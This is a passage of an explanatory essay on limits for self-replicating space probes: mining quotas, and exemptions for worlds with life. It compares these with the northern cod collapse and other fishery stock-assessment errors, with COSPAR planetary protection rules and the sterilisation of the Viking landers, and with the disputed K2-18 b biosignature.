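A newly arrived probe also cannot use a theory of how the system formed to calculate how much material earlier probes have taken. Pitjeva and Pitjev note that models of the Kuiper belt's formation require it to have started with 10 to 30 Earth masses. At least 99.8 per cent of that has gone, and as far as anyone knows, none of it was mined. A probe that used the formation models as its baseline would conclude that earlier lineages had exhausted the quota long ago. The "original" stock therefore has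 to mean the amount present when the first probe arrived, which later probes can learn only from a record made at that time.

### The one-eighth proposal

Elvis, an astrophysicist, and Milligan, an ethicist, propose their one-eighth limit for humanity as a whole, over all generations. They would leave the other seven eighths of the Solar System as wilderness. They calculate that even an eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times Earth's iron ore reserves.

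Scientific American's *How Wild Should We Let the Solar System Be?* reports that Elvis had hoped an eighth of the asteroid belt would last something like 10,000 years, but he calculated 400. He and Milligan assume that use grows by 3.5 per cent a year, about as fast as the use of iron has grown since the industrial revolution. At that rate it doubles every 20 years. Once people had used an eighth of the belt, they would reach a quarter in 20 years, half in 40 and all of it in 60.

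Elvis and Milligan chose an eighth because it leaves those 60 years. They think an economy millions of times larger than today's would struggle to stop growing in less time, especially if powerful companies were profiting from the growth. A limit of one sixteenth would leave 80 years, but the economy would reach it 20 years sooner, so the exact fraction depends on a judgement about how quickly societies can change course.

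The result is sensitive to the growth rate. At 1 per cent a year from the same starting point, people would take more than 1,200 years to use an eighth of the belt and about 210 more to use the rest. Scientific American recalls an 1894 prediction that horse manure would bury London's streets nine feet deep within about five decades, which cars proved wrong. Milligan answers that limits exist even if a forecast fails, and that North America also seemed inexhaustible to people in the nineteenth century. Milligan and Elvis, in *Mars Environmental Protection*, apply the limit only while growth in space remains exponential and comparable to past growth on Earth.

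Mark Lupisella, a NASA engineer, likes the general attitude but told Scientific American that it is too early to attach a number to such a large and long-term policy. Milligan describes the proposal as a way to start a conversation. Lupisella's objection seems fair, since nobody has settled which materials count or how much of them there is, and Elvis says an inventory has to come first. Elvis and Milligan would also allow trade-offs. Settlers might eventually use more than an eighth of Mars if people protected more of the asteroid belt in return, and scarce features such as intact lava tubes would get special weight. A probe could make such trades only if its makers had decided before launch how much protection in one place offsets extra use in another.

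Likavčan (2025), in *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?*, rejects the idea that space is a wilderness, because planets and asteroids have always exchanged material. He still sees a place for conservation, but as something people build and maintain, as they do a nature reserve through laws and enforcement. The one-eighth argument largely survives this, since it depends on the danger of running out and doesn't require untouched asteroids to have value in themselves. But Likavčan is right that a reserve needs upkeep, because seven eighths of a belt will stay unmined only as long as later arrivals obey the limit or someone stops them.

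The arithmetic of doubling also applies to probes, but the case for a 60-year margin does not, because probes could stop at once if their rule worked. If one of Barlow's probes and all its descendants stayed in the Solar System and doubled in number every 1,000 years, they would take about 31,000 years to use 1 per cent of the asteroid belt and fewer than 7,000 more to use the rest.

### Whether a quota limits copying

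Barlow's plan would use far less material than either limit allows. His 10,000 probes total 10^14 kg, about the mass of one asteroid less than 5 kilometres across, so his estimate of a handful of minor planets and comets leaves plenty of material for the factory and for waste. Barlow estimates that a typical system has 10^22 to 10^23 kg of usable material if probes can mine only the smaller planets. He expects them to use all of it only if lineages went to war and dropped their limits.

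One per cent of the asteroid belt, 2.4 x 10^19 kg, would supply enough material for the 2.4 billion probes mentioned earlier. A site that launched 10,000 probes every 1,000 years would take 240 million years to build that many. A quota that limited the site to a single batch of 10,000 would have to be about 4 x 10^-8 of the belt's mass.

The number of copies also depends on what each one takes from the stock. The table uses figures from Freitas's design.

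| What each copy takes | Mass per copy, in kg | Copies from 1% of a stock as heavy as the asteroid belt |
|---|---|---|
| A large comet, broken up for its helium-3 | 2 x 10^17 | About 100 |
| Everything in the fuelled probe | 10^10 | 2.4 billion |
| Everything except fuel, which comes from a gas giant | 5.6 x 10^8 | 43 billion |
| Only the "seed", the package that starts a new factory | 4.4 x 10^5 | 54 trillion |

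The last row is the most worrying because a copy that never leaves the system doesn't need the fuel and engines for interstellar flight, which make up nearly all of a probe's mass. A mass quota is therefore weakest against a swarm that multiplies within one system.

A quota on a scarce element is tighter than one on total mass. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* notes that the design came with a list of requirements for 84 elements. For rhodium, a rare metal similar to platinum, Freitas allows about 600 tonnes per probe for heat shielding. If rhodium makes up about one part in ten million of the belt, roughly as it does in primitive meteorites, 1 per cent of the supply would be enough for 4 million probes. That is 600 times fewer than the mass quota allows, but still far more than anyone would need to explore one system. A heat shield made without rhodium would remove the limit.

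Whether the lineage also needs a local cap depends on the largest number of copies, N, that its makers would accept in one system. If m is the mass each copy takes, a quota alone is enough only when

q x M / m ≤ N

If N is 100 and the quota is 1 per cent of the belt, each copy would have to use at least 2.4 x 10^17 kg. Of the cases in the table, only the comet-eating probe comes close. The others need a local cap as well.

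A quota is still needed alongside a cap, because daughters that leave the system no longer count towards the cap but take their material with them for good. If 100 working probes each launched 10,000 daughters every 1,000 years, they would stay within a cap of 100 indefinitely but use up 1 per cent of the belt in 2.4 million years.

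## Fishery quotas set on wrong estimates

A probe that overestimates the mass of a belt will mine more than its makers intended. Fishery managers have often made the same kind of mistake, because they also set quotas for stocks that nobody can count directly. Decades of records show how large their errors were, how long the managers took to notice them, and what happened to the fish.

### From survey to quota

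Research ships tow nets to sample a fish stock across its range, and fishing boats report what they land. Technicians estimate the ages of sampled fish, often from growth rings in their ear bones. *The good practices of practicable alchemy in the stock assessment continuum* describes the usual "gold standard", a statistical model that combines these data into a single estimate of the population. Managers multiply the estimated biomass by a target fishing rate to get the total allowable catch, or quota. If they estimate 500,000 tonnes of fish and aim to take 20 per cent a year, the quota is 100,000 tonnes.

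These models usually estimate fish numbers better for past years than for the present year, which is the one the quota depends on. Suppose that from 1981 to 1990 boats catch 100 million fish born in 1980. At least that many must have been alive at the start of 1981, but nobody could have worked this out in 1984, when most of the catches were still to come.

The target rate comes from a theory of how stocks grow. In the simplest version,

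dB/dt = r x B x (1 - B/K) - C

Here B is the biomass, K is the biomass the stock would reach without fishing, r is its growth rate when it is small, and C is the annual catch. A catch is sustainable if it equals the growth, r x B x (1 - B/K). Growth is zero when there are no fish and zero again at K, where there is no room for more. Its slope, r x (1 - 2B/K), is zero at K/2, so the stock grows fastest at half its unfished size. That growth is the maximum sustainable yield:

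MSY = r x K / 4

If the carrying capacity K is a million tonnes and the intrinsic growth rate r is 0.4 a year, the maximum sustainable catch is 100,000 tonnes a year, which is 20 per cent of the 500,000-tonne stock that supports it.

If the stock is really 500,000 tonnes but managers estimate 750,000, a quota of 20 per cent of their estimate is 150,000 tonnes. They could fix the quota at that tonnage or recalculate it every year as 20 per cent of a new estimate. If each new estimate is also 50 per cent too high, the recalculated quota will be 30 per cent of the real stock each year.

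| Year | Stock with a fixed quota of 150,000 tonnes | Stock with a yearly quota of 20% of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 2 | 399,000 | 414,000 |
| 4 | 285,000 | 366,000 |
| 6 | 135,000 | 335,000 |
| 8 | 0 | 314,000 |

The fixed quota takes a growing share of a shrinking stock and destroys it in the eighth year. With the fixed fraction, the catch shrinks along with the stock, which settles at 250,000 tonnes, half what the managers intended, and yields 75,000 tonnes a year instead of 100,000. But if the estimates are always twice the real stock, even the fixed fraction lets boats take 40 per cent a year. The stock cannot grow faster than that even when it is small, so it dwindles towards nothing.

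### Northern cod up to 1992

Northern cod live off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), they once supported one of the world's largest fisheries, and catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968. The spawning stock (the mature fish) shrank until the late 1970s.

In 1977, Canada extended its fishing zone to 200 nautical miles and took control of most of the fishery from foreign fleets. It set a quota of 135,000 tonnes for 1978, and the stock began to recover. The government raised the quota to 266,000 tonnes by 1984, and it was still at that level in 1988. The policy was to take about a fifth of the fishable stock each year, so a quota of 266,000 tonnes implied a fishable stock of about 1.3 million tonnes.

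By early 1989, government scientists had concluded that their earlier estimates were much too high. Keeping to the target rate would have required a quota of about 125,000 tonnes, which implies a stock of about 625,000. The government set the quota at 235,000 tonnes, 38 per cent of that stock. It cut the quota again in each of the next two years, to just under 200,000 tonnes and then 190,000, and lowered it to 120,000 in February 1992. On 2 July 1992, the fisheries minister, John Crosbie, closed the commercial fishery, and about 30,000 people lost their work.

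### Why the cod collapsed

Walters and Maguire (1996), in *Lessons for Stock Assessment from the Northern Cod Collapse*, explain that optimistic assessments lead managers to set quotas too high, and that optimistic long-term forecasts encourage the industry to build too many boats and processing plants. This overbuilding also makes later quota cuts harder, because more jobs depend on the fish.

One suspected source of the optimism was the trawlers' catch rate, the weight of fish caught per hour. Suppose 1,000 fish are spread evenly over 100 patches of sea. If half of them die and the rest gather in 50 patches, each patch still holds ten. Trawlers that can find those patches will catch as much per hour as before, although the stock has halved. During the 1980s, offshore trawlers kept catching cod at high rates while coastal trap fishers complained that few were arriving. It is less certain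 how much this misled the scientists. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* points out that researchers have not tested all the supposed lessons of the collapse against the available data.

Unreported catches are another problem. If a crew throws small cod overboard dead, the fish never appear in the landings, and a model may count them as natural deaths or miss them. In *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman (1997) studied six Canadian cod populations and found that estimates of how their numbers had changed differed considerably. They found no evidence that too few young fish had joined the stocks before the collapse, and calculated that they would almost certainly have detected a 20 per cent drop in their number. In *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic*, the same researchers studied 20 cod stocks and found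 that fishing had killed a very high share of the fish in the years before the stocks reached their lowest points.

Hutchings and Myers argued in 1994 that overfishing, rather than a change in the environment, destroyed the northern cod. Some government biologists disagreed. Myers and Cadigan (1994) explain in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse* that those biologists had inferred a rise in natural deaths from an analysis that treated the survey's errors for different ages of fish as independent. That assumption was doubtful because a survey that misses young cod in bad weather may well miss older ones too.

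The dispute continues. In Fisheries and Oceans Canada's current model, natural mortality peaks at 2.5 around 1992 to 1994, a rate at which only about 8 per cent of fish survive a year. The water was extremely cold at the time, and capelin, the small fish that cod depend on, had collapsed in 1991. But in the same model, fishing killed more cod than natural causes did for most of the period from the 1950s to the 1980s. The most plausible explanation is that overfishing had left the stock with little margin when conditions worsened.

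Boats had fished for several years under quotas that were perhaps twice what the policy intended before political delay made the problem worse. The quotas for 1989 to 1991 allowed about 250,000 tonnes more in total than an annual quota of 125,000 tonnes would have.

### Reopening the fishery

The closure was supposed to be temporary, but the commercial fishery stayed shut for 32 years. Small inshore fisheries continued in most of those years. Since 2004, fishing has killed less than 5 per cent of the older cod each year, yet the stock has grown only in spurts.

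Canada classifies fish stocks by comparing them with the biomass that would give the maximum sustainable yield. A stock below 40 per cent of that biomass is in the Critical Zone, and one above 80 per cent is in the Healthy Zone. In 2024, the government lifted the moratorium on northern cod after a revised assessment method and a new limit had moved the stock out of the Critical Zone. But the fisheries department itself said the spawning stock had been stable since 2016, so the new classification resulted more from the change in method than from growth in the stock.

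The stock has grown since. The department estimated it at 542,000 tonnes at the start of 2026, with a 95 per cent range of 423,000 to 696,000, and gives it a 70 per cent chance of being in the Healthy Zone. SeafoodSource's *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent* lists the commercial quotas as 18,000 tonnes in 2024, 38,000 in 2025 and 59,000 in 2026. In *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026), the government says the 2026 quota reflects a total harvest rate of 12 per cent.

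Oceans North (2026), a conservation group, had asked the government to hold the total catch from all sources at 42,867 tonnes until the stock had been growing for longer. It objects that nobody fully monitors recreational fishing, which the government had just expanded to seven days a week. The department projects that with a total catch of about 64,000 tonnes a year, slightly less than the new plan implies, the stock would have a 60 per cent chance of being in the Healthy Zone in 2029, but a 44 per cent chance of being smaller than in 2026.

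Two features of the assessment resemble the problems of the 1980s. The first is a conflict between the tagging data and other data on cod. Catches have risen but fishers have not returned more tags, so the tags suggest that fishing kills a smaller share of the stock than the catch reports and surveys indicate. Each new year of data changed the model's earlier estimates. The department made the estimates more stable by leaving out all tagging data since 2020, but that doesn't show which data were wrong. The department acknowledges that it still has to find out why so few tags come back.

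The second is that the department has repeatedly lowered the benchmark, its estimate of the biomass that gives the maximum yield, which its figures now put at about 594,000 tonnes. A stock of 500,000 tonnes would be at 71 per cent of a 700,000-tonne benchmark, outside the Healthy Zone, but is at 84 per cent of the current one, inside the zone. The department warns that the stock's apparent status has improved by more than the change in biomass supports.

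Even so, the new quota is much less dangerous than those of the 1980s. If the true stock is at the bottom of the department's range, the planned catch would take about 16 per cent of it, compared with 38 per cent in 1989. The stronger objection is that more than tripling the commercial quota in two years leaves little time to see the effect of each increase.

Other cod stocks have not recovered. Ardis (2026) reports in *South Coast Cod Stock Deep in Critical Zone* that the future of the commercial fishery off Newfoundland's south coast is still in question. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026), a stock farther south had 2,666 tonnes of spawning fish in 2025, about a quarter of its lower limit.

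### How often assessments are too high

Northern cod might be an unlucky case. *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries* (Edgar, Bates and colleagues, 2024) examines how common such errors are by comparing old assessments of 230 stocks with the latest one for each. If a 2010 assessment estimated that year's stock at 100,000 tonnes, and the latest puts it at 80,000, the 2010 estimate was 25 per cent too high. The paper measures each stock as a fraction of its largest recorded size.

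The old estimates were 11.5 per cent too high on average, and too high for about two thirds of the stocks. About 17 per cent of the estimates were more than 1.5 times the latest value, and 8.5 per cent were more than double.

The errors were worst for the most depleted stocks. With 14 years of hindsight, estimates for collapsed stocks had halved, while those for sustainably fished stocks had risen by 23 per cent. Older assessments of overfished stocks also tended to show an increase in their last two years that disappeared when newer data arrived. Edgar and colleagues call these increases phantom recoveries. They are especially harmful because managers may overestimate a stock, believe it is growing, and conclude that it needs no further protection. In The Conversation (2024), Edgar describes a case in which the Australian government allocated about A$24 million to buy back fishing permits.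 He thinks it could have avoided this cost by recognising the depletion a decade earlier.

The method has a weakness, because the latest assessment can also be wrong. If a stock's latest estimate is too low, the stock is more likely to be classed as overfished, and its older estimates will look too high by comparison. The same effect would make older estimates for healthy stocks look too low, which is the pattern Edgar and colleagues found. When they instead identified overfished stocks by their condition five years earlier, the results hardly changed. This only partly answers the objection, because an assessment's errors often persist from year to year. The average error across all 230 stocks does not depend on the grouping.

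*Taking stock of global fisheries* (Froese and Pauly, 2024) accepts the result and argues that current models overestimate how productive fish stocks are. Ray Hilborn, a fisheries scientist who often defends the record of fishery management, agrees that assessments can be badly wrong. In testimony for a sportfishing association (*Ray Hilborn presentation*, 2023), he said that the Pacific halibut commission had perhaps the best data in the world, yet had twice in 35 years found its assessments wrong by perhaps a factor of two.

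Hilborn objects more to how critics classify stocks. In *Ray Hilborn on the Global Fishing Index 2021 report*, Hilborn (2021) says that a stock managed for maximum yield will fluctuate around its target and fall below it half the time. If every stock below its target were called overfished, half the stocks in a perfectly managed country would be. A lower threshold can pass stocks that are well below the target. SLU (2026), a Swedish university, reports that 70 per cent of stocks in the Northeast Atlantic pass the safety level that managers there use, but fewer than half reach the size that gives the largest catches. The safety level averages only about 60 per cent of that size.

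### Dividing the quota into shares

Some critics blame the way governments control quotas. *Unnatural Disaster* (2000), published by Probe International, an advocacy group that favours property rights, argues that the Atlantic collapse would probably not have happened if fishers had held permanent rights to the stocks. A crew that shares one quota with other crews has to race for its fish, because the others will take whatever it leaves. It also has a reason to lobby for a larger quota. A crew that owns a fixed share of every year's quota, such as 2 per cent, does not need to race, and its share becomes more valuable as the stock grows.

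Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, examined records from 1950 to 2003 for 11,135 fisheries, 121 of which had introduced catch shares. They counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch fell below a tenth of its previous maximum. By 2003, about 27 per cent of all the fisheries had collapsed, but the rate was about half as high among those with catch shares.

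Because the fisheries with shares were not a random sample, with many in Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia, Costello and colleagues matched them with other fisheries in the same ecosystem, or of the same genus or species. After matching, the collapse rate was about 7 percentage points lower with shares, and each extra year with shares roughly cancelled the half-point annual rise in fisheries without them. The researchers found an even larger benefit when they compared the same fisheries before and after adopting shares.

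These checks make it less likely that governments simply gave shares to healthier stocks, but they cannot separate the effect of shares from the effects of other measures that governments may have introduced with them, such as better surveys and stricter enforcement. Shares also require a scientifically set total quota, which many of the other fisheries may not have had. Catch is a poor measure of the number of fish, because a strict quota reduces the catch even where the stock is recovering. Costello and colleagues acknowledge this last problem and think it makes their estimate of the benefit conservative.

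Quotas sometimes work without such shares. Northern cod recovered for a time after Canada cut its quotas in the late 1970s. In Edgar's sample, 137 of the 230 stocks were above the overfished line in their latest assessments, and on average those stocks had been growing. But the sample contains unusually well-studied fisheries, so it probably overstates how well quotas work in general.

### Buffers and cut-offs

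Managers can allow for errors in two ways. A precautionary buffer sets the target rate lower than the theory recommends. A cut-off reduces the rate when the estimated stock falls below an upper threshold, and stops fishing altogether below a lower one. Between the two thresholds, the rate is

h = h_target x (B_est - B_lower) / (B_upper - B_lower)

In the earlier example, the stock gives its maximum yield at 500,000 tonnes, so Canada's lines at 40 and 80 per cent of that level would be 200,000 and 400,000 tonnes. The table shows where the stock settles if every estimate is too high by the same factor. The buffer lowers the target rate from 20 to 15 per cent.

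| Estimate compared with the real stock | 20% a year | 20% with a cut-off | 15% a year | 15% with a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 500,000 | 500,000 | 625,000 | 625,000 |
| 1.5 times | 250,000 | 264,000 | 438,000 | 438,000 |
| 2 times | 0 | 182,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| 3 times | 0 | 106,000 | 0 | 119,000 |

The cut-off does little against a moderate error, because managers compare the same wrong estimate with the thresholds. If the estimate is 1.5 times the real stock, they don't start reducing the rate until the real stock has fallen to 267,000 tonnes. The buffer works much better against an error of this size, and it reduces the annual catch by only about 6 per cent if the estimates are correct. The cut-off matters when the error is too large for the buffer to handle.

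The size of the buffer should depend on how large the errors usually are. Cutting the target rate by a third would fully offset an estimate 1.5 times the true value, but 17 per cent of the assessments in Edgar's sample were too high by more than that. Halving the rate would offset estimates up to twice the true value, leaving 8.5 per cent not fully offset. For northern cod, Fisheries and Oceans Canada has defined the two thresholds but not a maximum removal rate or a target biomass, so no complete rule fixes the quota in advance.

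### Asteroids do not breed

*Abrupt declines in fish productivity often precede stock collapses in marine fisheries* calculates how much a stock produces in year t from its biomass B and its catch C:

S(t) = B(t+1) - B(t) + C(t)

For an asteroid belt, S is zero apart from a little natural drift of material. The maximum sustainable yield is therefore zero, and a fixed annual quota would eventually exhaust any belt. A quota for a belt has to limit the total amount taken, as the earlier rules for shares of non-renewable material do.

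This also means that if a probe takes too much material from a belt, no later correction will put the excess back, whereas an overfished stock can regrow. If managers discover their mistake when the example stock is down to 250,000 tonnes and stop all fishing, it passes 500,000 tonnes again in three years. Northern cod recovered more slowly, taking more than three decades to come back even this far.

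Edgar and colleagues warn that a fish population may breed poorly once it falls below a critical size, and so keep shrinking after fishing has stopped. An asteroid belt has no such threshold because it does not reproduce. If a probe stops when a tenth of the belt is left, that tenth will remain. The probe's makers can therefore choose a cut-off purely by how much of the belt they want to leave.

A probe that estimated how much metal was left in a belt from its yield per tonne of rock would repeat the mistake of estimating fish stocks from trawlers' catch rates. If it mined the richest asteroids first and could always find another rich one, its yield would stay high until few were left. It should instead survey asteroids it does not intend to mine, much as research ships sample places where fishing boats don't go.

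Shared errors may be a bigger problem for probes than for fisheries. Fishery scientists assess stocks separately, so while estimates were too high for two thirds of the stocks Edgar and colleagues studied, they were too low for most of the rest. Probes with the same faulty software would overestimate every asteroid belt they reached. Edgar and colleagues recommend comparing several models and asking an independent team to look for pessimistic scenarios. A probe could similarly estimate a belt's mass both by counting its asteroids and by measuring its gravity, then base the quota on the lower figure.

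Corrections would also take longer to reach probes than fisheries. If the number of probes doubled every 1,000 years and a warning about a faulty sensor came from 5,000 light years away, the probes would be mining 32 times as fast when the warning arrived as when it was sent. A buffer therefore matters more for probes than for a fishery, where managers can revise the quota every year.

A probe can spot some survey errors more easily than fishery managers can. Fish stocks can grow, so managers may take years to recognise that an apparent recovery is an error in the estimate. An asteroid belt gains almost no mass, so if a new survey gives a higher estimate than the last, at least one of them is wrong, and the probe should stop mining until it finds out which.

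Exclusive shares would only partly work for probes. A lineage with a secure right to a tenth of a belt would have no reason to race its rivals for the ore. But it would gain nothing from leaving any unmined unless it expected to need the ore later, because ore does not multiply as cod do. Someone would also have to enforce the right, as governments do for fishers.

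## Leaving worlds with life alone

A quota limits how much of a system's material probes can take, but it does not protect anything in particular. A planet's native life cannot be restored if a factory destroys it or microbes from Earth displace it. A lineage could therefore exempt worlds with life from building and mining. To apply the exemption, a probe has to decide whether there is life, how sure it needs to be, and which bodies are then off limits.

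### Barlow's two options

Barlow suggests two procedures for a system in which a planet has complex life. In the first, the probe reports its discovery, builds a factory, explores the system thoroughly and then waits for instructions from Earth. In the second, it reports and waits without building anything. Only the second exempts the system, because in the first the factory is running before anyone on Earth has decided whether it should be there. A probe 10,000 light years away would wait 20,000 years for an answer.

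Barlow notes that if more than 90 per cent of systems had complex life, which he considers very unlikely, the second option would have to change so that some probes in those systems launched daughters anyway. The problem starts at about 90 per cent because each launching site in the later stages of his plan sends out about ten full probes. If nine systems in ten were off limits, an average of one of the ten probes would find a usable system, or 0.9 after losses in flight. Each generation of sites would then be smaller than the last, and the expansion would die out.

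The word "complex" leaves out many living worlds. Microbes have lived on Earth for at least 3.5 billion years and animals for only about 600 million, so a probe that arrived at a random moment in that history would probably have found no animals. Barlow does not tell probes to leave worlds with only microbes alone. Apart from the ten or so probes that set up new launching sites, he would later send full probes only to systems that deserve a closer look, including those with life. Without a wider exemption, a living world would therefore be more likely than a dead one to get a factory.

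### The rules for today's spacecraft

Space agencies already restrict what their spacecraft may do to worlds that might have life. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to explore other bodies "so as to avoid their harmful contamination", but does not define harmful contamination. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, maintains more detailed rules that sort missions into five categories. COSPAR (2026), the current version, describes the rules as voluntary and not legally binding.

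| Category | Missions | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| I | Any mission to a body of no direct interest for the origin of life, such as Jupiter's moon Io | Very few |
| II | Any mission to a body of interest that Earth life has only a remote chance of contaminating, such as a comet | Mostly records, including where any impact occurs |
| III | Flybys and orbiters of Mars and icy worlds | Clean-room assembly and limits on the risk of a crash or contamination |
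| IV | Landers on Mars and icy worlds | Limits on the microbes aboard, and sometimes sterilisation |
| V | Missions that bring samples back to Earth | For risky samples, containment or sterilisation |

The strictest rules for Mars apply to special regions, where Earth microbes could probably multiply or where Martian life may well exist. COSPAR counts a place as one where Earth microbes could multiply if it is warmer than -28°C and has a water activity above 0.5. Water activity measures how much of the water is available to living things, and pure water has a value of 1. A lander that touches down in a special region may carry at most 30 bacterial spores on its surfaces, compared with 300,000 for an ordinary lander.

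The temperature and water test is a better model for a built-in rule than the categories, because a probe could apply the test itself, while the categories depend on scientists reaching a consensus about each body. But the test's thresholds describe the limits of life on Earth. A probe could use them to identify where the microbes it carries might grow, but life with a different chemistry might live somewhere colder or drier.

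Category V is also relevant to self-replicating probes. A daughter probe made from freshly smelted metal would carry few microbes from Earth, but if its parent had mined a living world, the daughter could carry that world's microbes to the next star. COSPAR requires missions to "break the chain of contact" by sterilising or sealing in everything that touched such a world, and a factory would have to do the same for every probe it launched.

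COSPAR's time limits would be too short for self-replicating probes. Its rules protect Mars for 50 years after each launch and icy worlds for 1,000 years from the start of this century, the periods in which it expects scientists to do their first biological exploration. COSPAR cites a study of Jupiter's moon Ganymede, which found that material from a crashed spacecraft would take at least 7,000 years to reach ice warmer than -28°C. That delay satisfies the 1,000-year rule but would not be long enough for a factory that might work on Ganymede for a million years.

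### How Sagan and Coleman calculated the risk

COSPAR's early limits drew on a calculation by the astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman. They wanted scientists to carry out a large programme of experiments on Mars, with perhaps 60 landers, before there was much chance of a spacecraft contaminating it. Harrison and North (1973) reconstruct the reasoning in *The Probabilistic Structure of Planetary Contamination Models*.

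Suppose a spacecraft releases k live microbes, and each has a small chance P_g of multiplying and contaminating the planet. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 - P_g)^k, which is very close to 1 - k x P_g when k x P_g is small. The chance of contamination is therefore about k x P_g. Nobody knows k in advance, so the formula uses its average, m:

P_c = m x P_g

Engineers can break m down into steps. In the version in the National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection*, the full product is

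P_c = N_0 x R x P_S x P_I x P_R x P_g

N_0 is the number of microbes aboard before sterilisation and R is the fraction that survive it. P_S is the chance that a microbe survives the flight, P_I is the chance that the craft reaches the surface, and P_R is the chance that a microbe gets out of the craft.

For example, a lander carrying 300,000 microbes would release 3,000 live ones on average if a tenth survived the flight, the lander was certain to reach the surface, and a tenth of the survivors got out. If heating first killed all but one in 10,000, it would release 0.3. The table shows these numbers multiplied by the values of P_g that the US National Research Council chose in a 1978 report.

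| Part of Mars | P_g | P_c without sterilisation | P_c with sterilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface outside the polar caps | Below 10^-10 | Below 3 x 10^-7 | Below 3 x 10^-11 |
| Underground outside the polar caps | 10^-8 | 3 x 10^-5 | 3 x 10^-9 |
| Polar caps | 10^-7 | 3 x 10^-4 | 3 x 10^-8 |

If the limit is 10^-4 per spacecraft, as it was for the Viking missions to Mars, this lander needs sterilising only if it is going to a polar cap. The decision depends on P_g, but estimates of P_g had little scientific basis. According to the National Academies, they varied by as much as ten orders of magnitude between 1964 and 1978.

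### Baking the Viking landers

NASA launched two Viking landers in 1975 to look for life on Mars. The National Academies' *Approaches to Bioburden Reduction for Lander Missions to Mars* describes how technicians assembled the landers in clean rooms and took thousands of samples, which showed fewer than 300 spores per square metre and fewer than 300,000 on each lander. They then sealed each lander in a protective shell and kept it at 111.7°C or more for 30 hours. From the known heat resistance of one species, they estimated that this reduced the number of spores 10,000-fold, to about 30 per lander. They did not count the surviving spores.

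The heating was difficult because the engineers had insulated the landers against the Martian night, so the insides warmed very slowly. Wolfson (1977), in *Post-Viking Planetary Protection Requirements Study*, reports that they blew hot nitrogen into each lander and added heat through the coolant lines of its nuclear generators. They took about 500 temperature measurements on a test model to find the coldest spots. They had already baked the components separately, which killed microbes buried inside and shortened the final heating.

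Protecting the life-detection experiment required more care than protecting Mars. The biologists wanted less than a one-in-a-million chance of contaminating their instrument, and they assumed that any microbe inside it would grow. NASA considered lowering P_g, the estimated probability that a microbe would grow on Mars, to 10^-9. The project's engineers found that they would then no longer need to bake the landers to protect Mars, but they decided to bake them anyway to protect the experiment. *New methodology for assessing the probability of contaminating Mars* puts the final risk at 6 in a million for each lander.

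### From probabilities to categories

Scientists argued about the limits from the start. In the 1960s, some thought that microbes would hardly ever escape from inside spacecraft and could not grow on Mars if they did. Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg (1967), in *Contamination of Mars*, replied that a single microbe dividing once a month could match the microbial population of Earth's soil in under ten years if nothing else limited its growth. Because the probabilities were uncertain by factors of 100 or more, they put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to relax the rules. Sterilisation can make a spacecraft more likely to fail, and scientists lose data when it does. When Steg and Cornell counted that loss in *Biological Losses and the Quarantine Policy for Mars*, the limits looked too strict.

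Harrison and North objected to the formula itself. The microbes' fates are not independent, because they all land on the same planet. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that Mars suits Earth microbes, and that they all thrive if it does and all die if it doesn't. A lander that releases 3,000 microbes then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contaminating Mars, about the same as a lander that releases one. For the first lander, the formula gives 3,000 in 10,000. Harrison and North expected the true chance to be between these two figures, but nobody could calculate where without knowing much more about Mars.

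In 1984, COSPAR replaced the overall probability limit with categories based on the type of mission and its target. The National Research Council supported the change in a 1992 report, saying that the chance of contaminating Mars was difficult or impossible to estimate. It also judged that Earth microbes were so unlikely to spread there that the main reason to clean a lander was to avoid misleading later searches for life. COSPAR added the special regions in 2002. It still limits the chance of contamination to 1 in 10,000 for icy worlds and, where no other figure applies, to 1 in 1,000.

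Limits of this size make sense for a few dozen missions but not for a lineage that visits the whole galaxy. If 1 per cent of Barlow's 4 x 10^11 systems had a living world, and probes had a 1 in 1,000 chance of contaminating each one, they would contaminate about 4 million worlds. To set the acceptable risk for each world, the makers would need to choose how many contaminated worlds they could accept in total and divide that by the number of living worlds they expected.

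### K2-18 b and Cheyava Falls

A probe can leave life alone only if it recognises that life is there, and scientists often disagree about evidence of life even when they have years to study it. K2-18 b is a planet 124 light years away, between Earth and Neptune in size. In *New Constraints on DMS and DMDS in the Atmosphere of K2-18 b*, Madhusudhan, Constantinou and colleagues (2025) analysed starlight that had passed through the planet's atmosphere and reported evidence for dimethyl sulfide, dimethyl disulfide or both, with at least one above about 10 parts per million. On Earth, dimethyl sulfide comes mostly from marine life.

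The result's reported significance was three sigma, which means that random noise would produce a signal this strong about 0.3 per cent of the time. The probability that the gas is present also depends on how common it is on such planets, so it is not simply 99.7 per cent. If one such planet in 1,000 had the gas and the test never missed it, the test would flag that planet and about 2.7 others by mistake, so a flagged planet would have only a 27 per cent chance of having the gas.

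The calculation also assumes that the team understood the noise. *Insufficient evidence for DMS and DMDS in the atmosphere of K2-18 b* (2025) reprocessed the observations with three separate methods, combined the telescope's near- and mid-infrared data, and found no statistically significant sign of either gas. *K2-18b Does Not Meet The Standards of Evidence For Life* (2025) concludes that noise in the mid-infrared instrument produced the signal. The result depended on how analysts grouped the wavelengths. Madhusudhan's grouping favoured the gases, but 87.5 per cent of the analyses using the critics' preferred grouping did not. The original claim looks weak. Even a secure detection would leave doubt about life, because astronomers have found dimethyl sulfide in a comet.

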